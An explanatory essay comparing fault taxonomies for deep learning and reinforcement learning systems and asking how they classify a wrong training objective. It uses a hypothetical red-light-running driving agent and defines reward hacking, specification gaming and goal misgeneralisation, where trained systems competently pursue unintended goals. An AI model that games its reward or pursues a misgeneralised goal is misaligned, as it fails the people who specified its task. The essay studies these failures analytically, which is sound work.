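# Fault taxonomies of deep learning systems and how they treat a wrong objective

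## Faults, specifications and unintended goals

A fault taxonomy classifies the causes of failure in a certain kind of system. Engineers use these taxonomies to decide what to test, what to look for in a code review, and which artificial bugs to plant to check how good their tests are. In recent years researchers have compiled them for deep learning systems, whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to data and only partly from rules written by a programmer. They drew on bug reports, questions on programming forums and interviews with developers. Standards bodies in the car industry have made their own lists of the ways machine learning can go wrong in a vehicle.

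Many entries in the taxonomies describe something that broke, such as an array of the wrong shape or a mislabelled training set. But a system can also run exactly as its developers wrote it, train without problems, and then competently do something they did not want. Whether that is a fault depends on how "fault" is defined and on what counts as the system's specification.

### Fault, error and failure

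The usual vocabulary comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with when people can justifiably trust a computer system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system's function as what people intend it to do, and the functional specification as the description of that function. The service is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and it is correct when it implements the function. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

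An ordinary bug shows how a fault leads to an error and then to a failure. An online shop offers free delivery on orders of €50 or more, but the programmer types "greater than 50" instead of "greater than or equal to 50". That comparison is the fault. It stays dormant when customers spend €49 or €51, because the program still gets the right answer. An order of exactly €50 activates it, and the program stores a delivery charge of €5 instead of zero. The stored €5 is the error. If a voucher resets the charge to zero before anyone outside the program sees it, no failure occurs. The failure occurs if the €5 reaches the invoice and the shop overcharges the customer. If the customer's bookkeeping software then imports the invoice, the shop's failure becomes an external fault for that software.

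The word "adjudged" is deliberate. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell (2001) noted that one can always ask why the programmer made the mistake, and then ask why again. They wrote that "fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion". The stopping point varies with the viewpoint, so a developer, a repair shop and a semiconductor physicist may each name a different cause for the same error.

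A fault can also be outside the code. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that brought down 8.5 million Windows machines on 19 July 2024 by distributing a flawed configuration file. In Shaw's paraphrase, the company's initial analysis was that it had validated the code in February and released only data that night.

Other documents define fault, error and failure differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, where an error can be a human action, a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software, and a failure is the loss of a required function or an inability to perform it "within specified limits". In these definitions the error comes before the fault, and failure is judged partly against specified limits, whereas the 2004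 scheme uses the intended function. The 2004 meanings apply below.

### When the specification is wrong

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by whether a system performs its intended function. A specification is only a description of that function, so a service can fail either because it does not comply with the specification or because the specification does not adequately describe the function. In the second case, a system can meet its whole specification and still fail its users, and the fault lies in the specification.

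Suppose the shop's managers meant to offer free delivery only within the country, but the rule they gave the programmer left out "within the country". The programmer codes the rule correctly, and the shop sends a €50 parcel to New Zealand at its own expense. Avižienis and colleagues would call the missing words an omission. They also list specification faults of commission, such as misinterpretations, unwarranted assumptions and typing mistakes. They concede that people may recognise a failure like the shop's only after it has happened, for instance from its consequences, and that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

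The 2004 scheme also separates mistakes, which the developer is unaware of making, from bad decisions, which the developer makes deliberately without realizing they will cause harm. A manager who forgot about foreign orders made a mistake, while one who left the restriction out to keep the checkout page simple made a bad decision. Both count as faults even without malice.

Shaw mainly discusses why specifications leave things out. Much of what makes software fit for its purpose is tacit, either because the client didn't think to mention it or because it is a norm so familiar that the client isn't aware of holding it. Shaw therefore distinguishes several checks, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing the others: whether a module's code is correct, whether the whole system conforms to its specification, whether the specification faithfully captures the requirement, and whether the result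 is fit for its purpose in the world.

### Training, loss and reward

A deep learning system contains a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. In the simplest case, the training program gives the network examples with known answers, measures how far its outputs are from those answers, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference.

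The loss function measures how far a network's outputs are from the correct ones, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. For a network that names the colour of a traffic light, a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right colour. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

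In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that acts) tries things out in an environment, often a simulated one, and a reward function scores what it does, without a list of right answers. Training adjusts the parameters to increase the total reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. "Objective" here means a loss function or a reward function. Neither kind of training includes a step that compares the objective with what the developers intended.

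### Three ways to run a red light

A hypothetical driving agent learns in a simulator, and its developers want it to cover ground quickly and obey traffic lights. The reward that would express this is *d* − 1000*v* points, where *d* is the number of metres covered and *v* is the number of red lights run. In a 20-second stretch with one red light, the agent covers 100 metres if it obeys the light and 150 if it runs it. Obeying earns 100 points, and running the light earns 150 − 1,000, or −850. Any penalty above 50 points would have made obeying the better choice, so 1,000 is far more than enough.

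Three versions of this agent all run a red light on an empty road.

In the version with a *coding error in the objective*, the design document includes the penalty, but the programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus. The code computes *d* + 1000*v*, so running the light earns 1,150 points and obeying it earns 100. Training works correctly and produces an agent that runs as many red lights as it can.

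In the version with the *wrong objective, correctly coded*, nobody wrote a penalty for running a red light. The design document specifies distance, and the code correctly computes it as *d*. Running the light earns 150 points, while stopping earns 100. As in the example of the parcel to New Zealand, the developers left out the rule about red lights because they took it for granted.

In the version with the *right objective, wrong goal learned*, the design and the code both have the correct penalty. But in training, cars queued at every red light and never at a green one. An agent that drove around the queue and crossed on red lost 1,000 points, so training steered it towards stopping. The rules "stop for red lights" and "stop for queued cars" both earned exactly 100 points every time in training, and this agent learned the second. At an empty red light, it drives on and scores −850.

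| Case | Reward in the code | Obeying the light | Running the light | Where the mismatch lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error in the objective | *d* + 1000*v* | 100 | 1,150 | Between design and code |
| Wrong objective, correctly coded | *d* | 100 | 150 | Between the developers' wishes and the design |
| Right objective, wrong goal learned | *d* − 1000*v* | 100 | −850 | Between the code and the learned behaviour |

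A bystander at the junction could not tell these three agents apart. An engineer with only the reward log would notice a problem in only one, the agent that stops for cars, and only after it had met a red light with no other cars there.

Slightly more varied training would have exposed the rule about cars, but someone would have had to think of empty roads beforehand. If one stretch in a hundred had a red light on an empty road, that rule would average 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 850 = 90.5 points, against 100 for the rule about lights, and training could have favored the latter.

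### Names from AI alignment

In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, *objective misspecification* means that a loss or reward function is coded correctly but does not express what the developers wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "goal misspecification", where the goal that a developer or user gives a model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one.

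A misspecified reward tends to produce *reward hacking*, in which a system scores highly on its reward function in a way its designers did not want. In the 2004 vocabulary, the misspecified reward is a fault, and reward hacking is part of what it leads to. Dharna and colleagues distinguish agents that exploit the reward from agents that exploit bugs or missing constraints in the training environment, because the two usually need different repairs, though they admit the boundary is fuzzy. For example, suppose the driving agent's reward code is correct but the simulator registers a red-light violation only with probability *p*. Running the light then earns 150 − 1000*p* on average, which is more than 100 whenever *p* is below 0.05, so the agent still gains by running it.

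The agent that stops for cars is a case of *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) apply the term when a system in a new situation still has the capabilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal. They count a system as capable of a task if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well. An agent whose camera cannot detect red lamps therefore lacks the capability, as does one that veers into the kerb because its camera is mounted upside down. On their account, which of two equally successful rules a network learns depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters.

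The terms are not quite settled. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an "underspecified" specification is a source of goal misgeneralisation, because several goals fit it on the training data but call for different behaviour on new data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes "under-specification" as a frequent cause of goal misspecification, and notes that misspecification and misgeneralisation can occur in one system. The driving agent would have both problems if it had no penalty for speeding and had learned to stop only for cars.

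A larger difference from software engineering is in the meaning of "specification". Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective (what the designers wish for), the design objective (the scoring function they use) and the revealed objective (whatever best describes the resulting behaviour). Specification gaming, their term for the exploitation of a flawed objective, arises from a gap between the ideal and the design objective. Typing a plus sign instead of a minus can create that gap, and so can forgetting a penalty, so their scheme groups the coding error with the wrong objective. A software engineer would separate them, because only the coding error departs from the design document.

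### What would count as evidence

Under the 2004 definitions, all three agents fail because they were supposed to stop, and each failure must have been caused by a fault. For the coding error, the fault is the plus sign, and for the wrong objective, it is the omission in the specification. For the agent that learned the wrong goal, the fault could be the lack of empty roads in the training data, the parameters that training produced, or the decision to deploy the agent in conditions it had never encountered. The definitions don't specify which of these to record. The car industry's standard ISO 21448 has a separate term, functional insufficiency, for shortcomings that can cause harm even though nothing has malfunctioned.

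A coding error and a wrong objective can produce the same code and the same trained agent. If the design document included the penalty but the programmer forgot to implement it, the code is still *d*, as in the wrong-objective case, but the fault is a coding error. The two can be told apart only by checking the design document, which is impossible if the team never wrote down the design except as the reward function.

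One could ask the developers what they intended, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the event, and that if every bad outcome counts as proof of misalignment, the term becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. Harm is an unreliable sign of misalignment, because an aligned system can cause it by accident and a misaligned one may not cause any. Accepting only intentions recorded beforehand would avoid the problem of reconstruction, but it would also exclude many real cases of a wrong objective, because what people leave out of a specification is often something they never thought to write down anywhere.

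We can therefore ask whether each taxonomy or standard counts a wrong objective as a fault when it is correctly coded, and whether it counts it as a fault when a system learns the wrong goal from a right objective. If either counts, we can ask which category it belongs to and what evidence someone would need to classify it.

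## The 2020 taxonomy of real faults in deep learning systems

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, sorted 375 faults into 92 types. They found the faults in public code repositories, on a programming forum and in interviews with developers. Other researchers have since built fault benchmarks and testing tools on the taxonomy, and *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) still uses its categories.

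Humbatova and colleagues count something as a fault if the deep learning component's behaviour is "inadequate for the task at hand" and the root cause is a human mistake during development or training. They equate inadequate behaviour with functional insufficiency, a term from ISO/PAS 21448:2019, the forerunner of ISO 21448. A system can therefore have a fault even if its code has no bugs, for instance because someone trained the network on unrepresentative data. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) keeps essentially the same definition.

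On this definition, the driving agent that earns reward only for distance has a fault, as long as "the task at hand" includes stopping at red lights. Its developers made a mistake when they forgot the penalty. The case would be less clear if they had left it out on purpose to keep the reward simple, which Avižienis and colleagues would call a bad decision rather than a mistake. *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2024) puts such shortcuts in a separate class, distinguishing unintentional bugs from poor design choices that developers admit to having made for convenience. It gives a badly chosen loss function as an example of how much such a choice can matter in deep learning.

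The researchers may have defined a fault only after they had sorted the cases. A preprint by Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) has the same title and the same 375 faults, but no definition of a fault. The contents of the taxonomy therefore probably depended more on the researchers' rules for collecting and labelling cases than on this definition.

### How the researchers built it

Humbatova and colleagues thought deep learning was changing too fast for a fixed list of categories, so they built their taxonomy from real cases. They read each case, gave it a short label describing its cause, and grouped similar labels into a tree. The most specific types in the tree are called leaf categories.

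The cases came from people using TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three popular frameworks (libraries of ready-made code for building and training networks). The researchers read 1,059 artefacts, meaning individual items such as a forum thread or a code change:

- 477 discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers
- 271 issues (reported problems) and pull requests (proposed changes) on GitHub, a site where developers share code
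- 311 commits (saved changes to code), also on GitHub

At least two researchers labelled each artefact. Only 149 of the 1,059 artefacts described a fault specific to deep learning with a cause the researchers could identify, and these produced 65 leaf categories. The researchers stopped after the sixth round of labelling because it produced no new intermediate categories. That round still added 13 leaf categories from 48 relevant artefacts, so labelling more artefacts would probably have added others.

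They also suspected that public posts mostly show problems in code, so two of them interviewed 20 developers (10 researchers and 10 practitioners). The interviews lasted 37 minutes on average. Each began with an open question about the problems and bugs the person had faced, then moved to specific topics, including training data, model structure, hardware and the loss function. The team kept 226 mentions of faults from the transcripts, and these added 27 leaf categories to the taxonomy.

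### The five headings

| Heading | From artefacts | From interviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 37 | 160 | 197 |
| Model | 29 | 45 | 74 |
| Tensors and inputs | 53 | 20 | 73 |
| API | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| GPU usage | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| All | 149 | 226 | 375 |

*Model* faults are in the structure of the network. One interviewee's team had assumed that two parts of their network needed at least four layers each, but got better results with half as many.

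*Tensors and inputs* covers data of the wrong shape, type or format. A tensor is an array of numbers, and many operations work only if the arrays have matching dimensions. One interviewee had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order and never understood how the program still ran.

*API* faults are mistakes in using a framework's commands (its application programming interface), such as leaving out a necessary call or putting it in the wrong place. *GPU usage* covers mistakes with graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. A program might refer to the wrong processor or fail to transfer its data to the right one.

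The *Training* category contains more than half of all the faults. It includes poor training data, mistakes in preparing the data, unsuitable settings, and problems with the loss function or with testing. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. One interviewee found that changing it by a factor of 10 or 100 altered accuracy by up to 10% to 15%.

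All five headings cover parts of the system or steps in building it. None covers requirements, where one might expect to find a mistake about what the system should do. The nearest matches are two branches of Training, one for the loss function and one for validation and testing.

### Choosing and calculating a loss

The loss-function branch has 23 of the 375 faults, about 6%.

| Leaf category | From artefacts | From interviews |
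|---|---|---|
| Wrong selection of loss function | 1 | 11 |
| Wrong loss function calculation | 5 | 4 |
| Missing loss function | 0 | 1 |
| Missing masking of invalid values to zero | 1 | 0 |

A wrong calculation occurs when developers make an error implementing their own loss function. The driving agent with a plus sign in place of a minus would belong here if a reward function counts as a kind of loss function. None of the leaf categories mentions rewards, and other researchers published separate taxonomies for reinforcement learning in 2021 and 2024.

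Wrong selection of loss function means choosing a loss that "may not adequately represent the optimisation goals" developers expect a model to achieve. Read literally, this definition includes a wrong objective that is coded correctly, so the driving agent that earns reward only for distance belongs in this category.

Humbatova and colleagues give a narrower example. An interviewee wanted a more balanced loss than one that would "predict one class very well" and do badly on the others. To see how that happens, suppose that 5 of every 100 medical scans show a tumour. Network A gives every scan a 5% chance of a tumour, so it can't tell the scans apart. Network B gives scans with tumours an 80% chance and healthy scans a 30% chance.

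With the usual negative-logarithm loss, A averages about 0.20 and B about 0.35. Training would favor A, the useless network, because its loss is slightly lower on each of the 95 healthy scans. If the team weights the loss so that the two groups count equally, A averages 1.52 and B 0.29, and training would favor B.

The team in this example agreed that the task was to find tumours, but they picked a formula that served that purpose badly. A specialist could recognise the problem and recommend a standard remedy without asking about their aims. The driving agent's problem is different because its reward measures distance correctly, and nobody can fix it without realising that the developers also cared about red lights.

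The category can include both cases, but its name and example suggest a poor formula for an agreed task. The published counts don't separate the two, so at most 12 of the 375 faults under this label could be wrong objectives in the stricter sense, and possibly none are.

The choice of what a network should predict is harder to place in the taxonomy. For example, a hospital that wants to find the patients who most need extra care might train a network to predict next year's medical bills. Its billing records are accurate, and it uses a standard loss for predicting amounts, the squared difference between the predicted and actual bill. The network would still overlook people who are seriously ill but rarely see a doctor.

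The objective is wrong because bills are a poor stand-in for need. *Wrong selection of loss function* fits this fault badly because the formula is sensible for predicting bills. *Wrong labels for training data*, a leaf category with 13 faults, also fits badly, because Humbatova and colleagues describe it in terms of the difficulty of getting correct labels, and these labels record the bills correctly. Two engineers could reasonably classify this fault differently.

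### Badly chosen measures and missing data

The validation and testing branch includes *wrong performance metric*. A performance metric is the score developers use to judge a network after training. In the tumour example, accuracy would be a bad metric because a network that labels every scan healthy is 95% accurate.

A bad metric can hide a wrong objective. If the driving team also tests its agent only by distance covered, an agent that runs red lights will look successful. An engineer could record the metric as a second fault, alongside the reward, but correcting the metric would not change the agent's behaviour. The category has only two instances, one from the artefacts and one from the interviews.

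The agent that learned to stop for queued cars had the right reward, so the fault was not in the loss function or the metric. The closest category is *training data quality*, whose leaf categories include *not enough training data* and *unbalanced training data*, because the developers never included an empty road with a red light in the training data. This diagnosis would be reasonable, and the team could use it to decide what to add. But the same label would apply to an agent that had seen too few roads to steer properly. The taxonomy classifies faults by cause, not effect, so the record would not show that this agent drove competently towards the wrong goal.

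### What 21 other developers reported

To check the taxonomy, Humbatova and colleagues surveyed 21 developers they had not interviewed. The respondents read descriptions of 15 fault categories, with examples, and reported for each whether they had ever encountered a fault of that kind. If they had, they also rated its severity and the effort needed to identify and fix it.

Among them, 65% were familiar with loss-function faults and 60% with faults in validation and testing. Of those familiar with loss-function faults, 54% rated them major, 31% critical and 15% minor. These percentages are consistent with seven of 13 people answering "major", four "critical" and two "minor". Only training data had a larger share of major or critical ratings, at 94% compared with 85% for loss functions.

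This is decent evidence, though from only 13 people, that problems with loss functions are common and serious. It is weaker evidence about wrong objectives, because respondents rated the whole loss-function category at once. Someone who had typed a wrong sign and someone who had optimised for the wrong thing would both have answered "yes".

The survey ended by asking for faults that the categories had missed, and seven respondents suggested one. Three described ordinary coding problems and one described an effect instead of a cause. The other three were a missing API call, poor memory management and a wrong selection of features, all of which Humbatova and colleagues could place in existing categories. They mention no request for a category of unintended goals, but respondents had to recall without prompting what the list had left out.

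### How a wrong objective would get through the filters

Suppose the driving agent rewarded only for distance were an open-source project, and nobody had noticed that it ran red lights. There would be no issue, corrective commit or forum question about the fault, so a study of bug reports could not include it, whatever filters it used. Even if somebody had noticed, several of the filters would still tend to remove the case.

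Humbatova and colleagues first looked for established projects on GitHub. They removed those with fewer than five contributors, no open issues, fewer than 100 commits or little popularity, and then removed tutorials and collections of examples. This left 564 projects, and they took the 100 with the most relevant activity for each framework. None of these steps concerns objectives directly, but they exclude small research projects and all private company code.

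The next filter, which has more effect, kept only issues and pull requests labelled "bug", "defect" or "error". A developer who sees the agent run a red light might label the missing penalty an enhancement, since the program does what the design document says. For commits, the message had to contain "fix" or "solve" together with a word such as "bug", "problem" or "error". "Fix sign error in training reward" would pass, but "Add red-light penalty to training reward" would not, even though both commits repair the same behaviour. The filter is therefore more likely to keep a coding error than a wrong objective.

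The researchers then checked a random sample of 100 of the remaining artefacts and found that 97 had nothing specific to do with deep learning, so they kept only artefacts that contained at least one of 105 technical words, including "layer", "train" and "tensor". This filter cut the commits from 28,423 to 1,981 and the issues and pull requests from 8,577 to 1,392. It was a sensible way to avoid reading thousands of ordinary bug reports, but it would also remove a complaint in plain language, such as "car ignores red lights when the road is empty", unless someone used a technical word in the discussion.

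On Stack Overflow, the researchers dropped questions with "how", "install" or "build" in the title, to avoid general requests for instructions. But someone whose system has learned the wrong thing may well ask a "how" question too, such as "How do I make my agent stop at red lights?" The researchers also required an accepted answer, which is one the asker has marked as solving the problem. They then took up to 1,000 of the most viewed questions for each framework. Selecting by views favours problems that many people share, such as a confusing error message, over a mistake in how one team defined good driving.

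An artefact that survived all this still had to get through the labelling. The researchers set aside three kinds:

- *False positives* had nothing to do with fixing a problem, or concerned a bug in the framework itself.
- *Generic* cases were common programming errors, such as a loop that stops at the wrong point.
- *Unclear* cases were specific to deep learning, but the reader could not trace the cause.

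The plus sign in the driving agent's reward might have been classified as "generic". An agent with an unintended goal could easily be classified as "unclear", because its developers may see what it does wrong long before they work out that the reward is missing a term.

Most of these rules exist for a good reason, but a study without them would have different categories. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) covers problems that people report when using such frameworks for large language models. It kept reports that were not about defects and added two categories for them, user questions and user requirements that the software did not yet meet. Those requirements concern the frameworks, not the goals of trained systems. Still, many complaints about an objective would take the same form, "the software does not do what I need", and a search for bugs removes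 a large share of such complaints.

The faults that got through were often easy to see. Humbatova and colleagues found that, among the faults from GitHub and Stack Overflow, 76% of wrong tensor shapes, 80% of API faults and 85% of faults in layer properties had caused a crash or an error message. A correctly coded objective produces no error message, even if the result is unwanted.

### What the interviews added

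The interviews are the best evidence that the filters did not determine the whole taxonomy. About twelve hours of interviews with 20 people produced 27 of the 92 leaf categories. Humbatova and colleagues also created two intermediate categories at this stage, training data quality and training process. Training data quality had two instances from the artefacts and 60 from the interviews.

The loss-function faults differ in the same way. Five of the seven found in artefacts are wrong calculations, and only one is a wrong selection. In the interviews, 11 of 16 are wrong selections. The numbers are small, but this is the pattern to expect if bug reports mostly record code that departs from a plan, while interviewees also remember plans that turned out badly.

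Stack Overflow may be a particularly poor guide to professional work. The researchers interviewed several of the site's most active answerers, who all agreed that its questions do not fully represent the problems of real projects, and one called the site and professional work "two worlds, completely different worlds".

The interviewers asked directly about loss functions, which probably accounts for some of the 11 mentions. Humbatova and colleagues do not list any question about whether a system had ever met its objective and still done something its developers didn't want. Interviews avoid the filters on labels and titles, but an interviewee could have raised such a case under the opening question only after noticing it.

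### Two earlier studies of deep learning bugs

Two earlier studies used similar material, and neither has a category for the objective. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs*, examined 175 bugs, 87 from Stack Overflow and 88 from GitHub. They considered only mistakes in program code, not defects in the training data. They too excluded forum questions containing "how", "install" or "build", and they searched for commits with words such as "bug", "wrong" and "crash".

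Their seven root causes include API misuse, arrays of the wrong shape and a class for everything else. The closest to a wrong objective is *incorrect model parameter or structure*. One of their examples in that class is a fault in a loss function, but it was a numerical error and involved no disagreement about what the loss should measure. For certain inputs the program had to multiply zero by the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, and it crashed after about 8,000 training steps. Adding a tiny constant to the formula solved the problem.

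Zhang and colleagues also describe how developers identified bugs that did not cause a crash. A network makes some mistakes even when its code is correct, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of a bug. Developers instead compared the overall accuracy and loss with the values they expected, or watched whether accuracy rose and loss fell during training. The loss was therefore part of the *test oracle*, the software testing term for whatever determines whether behaviour is correct. A wrong objective would pass this test as long as training succeeded. For example, the agent that earns reward for distance would show a steadily rising score.

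Some bugs in their collection escaped these checks. Four had no visible effect on the results, and Zhang and colleagues report that developers discovered such bugs by reading the code. Code review could also catch the plus sign in the driving agent's reward. With the missing penalty, the code matches the design, so a reviewer would catch the fault only by thinking about what the agent was for.

Islam, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) did a larger study, *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics*, of 2,716 Stack Overflow posts and 500 GitHub commits about five frameworks. They found 970 bugs and classified them by type, root cause and effect. None of their ten root causes concerns the objective. The nearest bug type is the *processing bug*, which includes choosing the wrong algorithm, and the nearest effect is *incorrect functionality*, where software behaves unexpectedly without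 any error or warning. This effect accounts for about 12% of the bugs on average. In their example, a program displayed a black image because it had rounded every value below 1 down to zero.

Their filters were stricter than those of Humbatova and colleagues in one respect. A post had to contain code and have a score above 5, and the best accepted answer had to correct the asker's use of a framework's API. This excluded posts by developers who used the API correctly but pursued the wrong objective, even if they scored highly. More than 66% of the remaining bugs caused a crash.

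Islam and colleagues also assigned each bug to one of seven stages of development. The first stage is data collection, so the decision about what the system should do comes before all seven.

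## Two fault taxonomies for reinforcement learning, 2021 and 2024

The 2020 taxonomy has categories for a wrong loss function, but they don't mention rewards. Two later taxonomies deal specifically with reinforcement learning. A bad reward function is not in the 2021 taxonomy, but it is the most common fault in the 2024 one.

### From 761 artefacts to 27 faults

In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) made what they believe was the first attempt to classify faults in programs that train a neural network by reinforcement learning. They searched Stack Overflow for questions tagged with "reinforcement-learning" or with one of four frameworks (OpenAI Gym, Dopamine, Keras-rl and Tensorforce). They found 2,072 questions, of which 329 had an accepted answer. To these 329 they added 432 closed issues from the frameworks' GitHub pages, for a total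 of 761 artefacts.

They then discarded framework bugs and common programming errors, much as Humbatova and colleagues had. This left 47 reported problems and, after the last round of labelling, 27 faults. Some of the same researchers later studied developers' difficulties more widely in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* (Morovati, Tambon and colleagues, 2023). They report that the 2021 team kept only the 24 of 329 Stack Overflow questions that explicitly included a fault. That would leave only three faults from the 432 GitHub issues, which is plausible because people mostly use a framework's issue page to report bugs in the framework.

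The requirement for an accepted answer had already removed 84% of the questions. Nikanjam and colleagues read a random sample of 207 of the removed questions to see why they had no accepted answer. About 27% were "implementation issues", a group that included questions from people who wanted to apply reinforcement learning to their own problems, such as getting a vehicle to seek a target. The researchers remark that such questions have no absolute answer. If the sample was representative, about 470 of the removed questions were implementation issues, which is more than all the questions the team kept.

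Questions about rewards are often of this kind. For example, there is no single correct reward for a vehicle that seeks a target. The filter therefore probably removed many discussions of rewards before anyone had to decide whether a bad reward is a fault.

### Eleven types and one example

| Group | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Interacting with the environment | Not advancing the environment to its next state; not detecting the end of an episode; not resetting or closing the environment |
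| Exploring the environment | No exploration; an unsuitable rate of exploration |
| Updating networks | Wrong update rule; unsuitable update frequency; updating the wrong network or parameters; wrong calculation of gradients |
| Output layer | Output that does not suit the task or algorithm; wrong activation function |

An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Gradients are the quantities that indicate which way to adjust each parameter during training, and an activation function is a formula that a layer applies to its results.

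Nikanjam and colleagues illustrate missing exploration with a Stack Overflow question about CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The developer's program used a deep Q-network, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate, and its reward got stuck at a mediocre level.

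Suppose that in some position the network estimates 12 points for pushing left and 10 for pushing right, when pushing right would bring 50. The agent pushes left and gets about 12 points, which confirms the estimate. It may never correct its estimate for pushing right, because it never tries that action.

The accepted answer was to take a random action with probability 2^(−*n*/30), where *n* is the number of episodes so far. Every action is random at the start, half are random after 30 episodes, and about one in a thousand is random after 300. The agent therefore tries alternatives while its estimates are poor and relies on them once they have improved.

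The team then surveyed 19 people, 8 researchers and 11 developers. Of these, 89% had encountered missing exploration, and 63% rated it both major and hard to fix, the highest share for any of the 11 types.

Nikanjam and colleagues list 11 real faulty programs with their symptoms. Seven showed "bad performance", two learned unstably and two produced errors. In most of these cases, then, the reward was at least part of the test oracle, and the developer noticed the problem because the reward was low. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) observe in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that existing testing methods still typically use reward signals to detect failures, so the driving agent that earns reward only for distance would pass such a test.

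### Why the 2021 taxonomy leaves out rewards

At the end of the survey, participants could name problems the taxonomy had missed. Three participants raised the definition of the problem the agent has to solve, including evaluation metrics and the reward function. Nikanjam and colleagues set these comments aside as "not directly related to faults in DRL [deep reinforcement learning] programs". They don't argue for this, but the rest of their paper suggests two reasons.

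A reinforcement learning algorithm receives its reward from outside. In the CartPole program, a single line sends an action to the environment and gets back the new state, the reward and a signal that the episode has ended. The framework calculates the reward, so the developer in the example never had to write code for it. Nikanjam and colleagues limited their study to faults in using a neural network within a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a programmer could implement such an algorithm perfectly but run it with a terrible reward function.

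The other is that one can recognise most of the 11 types without knowing what the agent is for. The team's program, DRLinter, converts source code into a diagram of its parts and checks whether any are missing or wrong. For example, it reports a fault if a program starts an environment but never advances it to the next state. DRLinter found the faults the team had planted in all 15 test programs, and 75% of the faults in six real programs, with no false alarms. A check like this needs only a description of the algorithm. It could not establish that *d* is the wrong reward for the driving agent, because that depends on what the developers wanted.

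These are good reasons to leave rewards out of an automatic checker, but weaker reasons to say that a bad reward is not a fault. The paper also applies them inconsistently.

Nikanjam and colleagues merged their 11 fault types with most of the 2020 taxonomy, including its loss-function branch. The merged taxonomy lists a badly chosen loss function as a fault but not a badly chosen reward, although both determine the training objective.

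The researchers also count an unsuitable exploration rate as a fault, although no description of an algorithm gives the right rate for every task. Developers find out that a rate is unsuitable when the agent learns badly. A poor reward function can also make an agent learn badly, and the one comment on rewards that the researchers quote mentions the difficulty of defining them "for new environments for efficient learning".

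The reward function is sometimes part of the project's own code, because the frameworks let developers define their own environments. The plus sign in the driving agent's reward would be an ordinary mistake in that code, but none of the 11 types describes it. The team might have discarded it as a common programming error.

Under the 2004 definitions, the missing red-light penalty is a fault in the specification. Nikanjam and colleagues say that the reward function is not directly related to faults, which is a stronger claim than saying that they didn't study specifications. A developer who relied on their taxonomy might look for the cause of a failure everywhere except in the reward.

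The agent that learned to stop for queued cars has no obvious place either. Its closest category in the 2020 taxonomy was training data quality. Nikanjam and colleagues removed the categories for training data when they merged the taxonomies, because an agent gathers its own data by interacting with an environment. But the environment limits what data it can gather. If the simulator puts cars at every red light, the agent will never see a red light on an empty road, however many random actions it tries, so its problem is not a lack of exploration.

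### The 2024 taxonomy and the people it studied

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compiled a new taxonomy in *µPRL* as the basis for a mutation testing tool of the same name. The team included Humbatova and Jahangirova, who had led the 2020 study. The team collected 2,787 artefacts, 1,120 from GitHub and 1,667 from Stack Overflow and two related sites for data science and artificial intelligence. They started with the labels of Nikanjam and colleagues and added their own where none fitted.

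They count 48 fault types, though their diagram shows 45, with 112 instances in total. Eight of the types concern rewards.

| Fault type | Stack Exchange sites | GitHub | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal reward function | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Missing reward normalisation or scaling | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Suboptimal discount factor | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Potential of terminal step not fixed to zero | 0 | 2 | 2 |
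| Sparse reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward function not defined for entire range of behaviour | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unnecessary reward normalisation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrapping reward after observation normalisation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All reward faults | 18 | 17 | 35 |

A suboptimal reward function is the most frequent fault in the taxonomy, with more than twice as many instances as any other type. Missing exploration, which the 2021 survey participants rated most serious, has two instances.

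Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference to the developers they studied. In their view, the 2021 taxonomy covers mistakes developers make when they write a reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch. They were interested in developers who use reinforcement learning "as a tool to address an engineering problem" and take the algorithm from a reliable library. They therefore selected 43 GitHub projects that use one such library, StableBaselines3.

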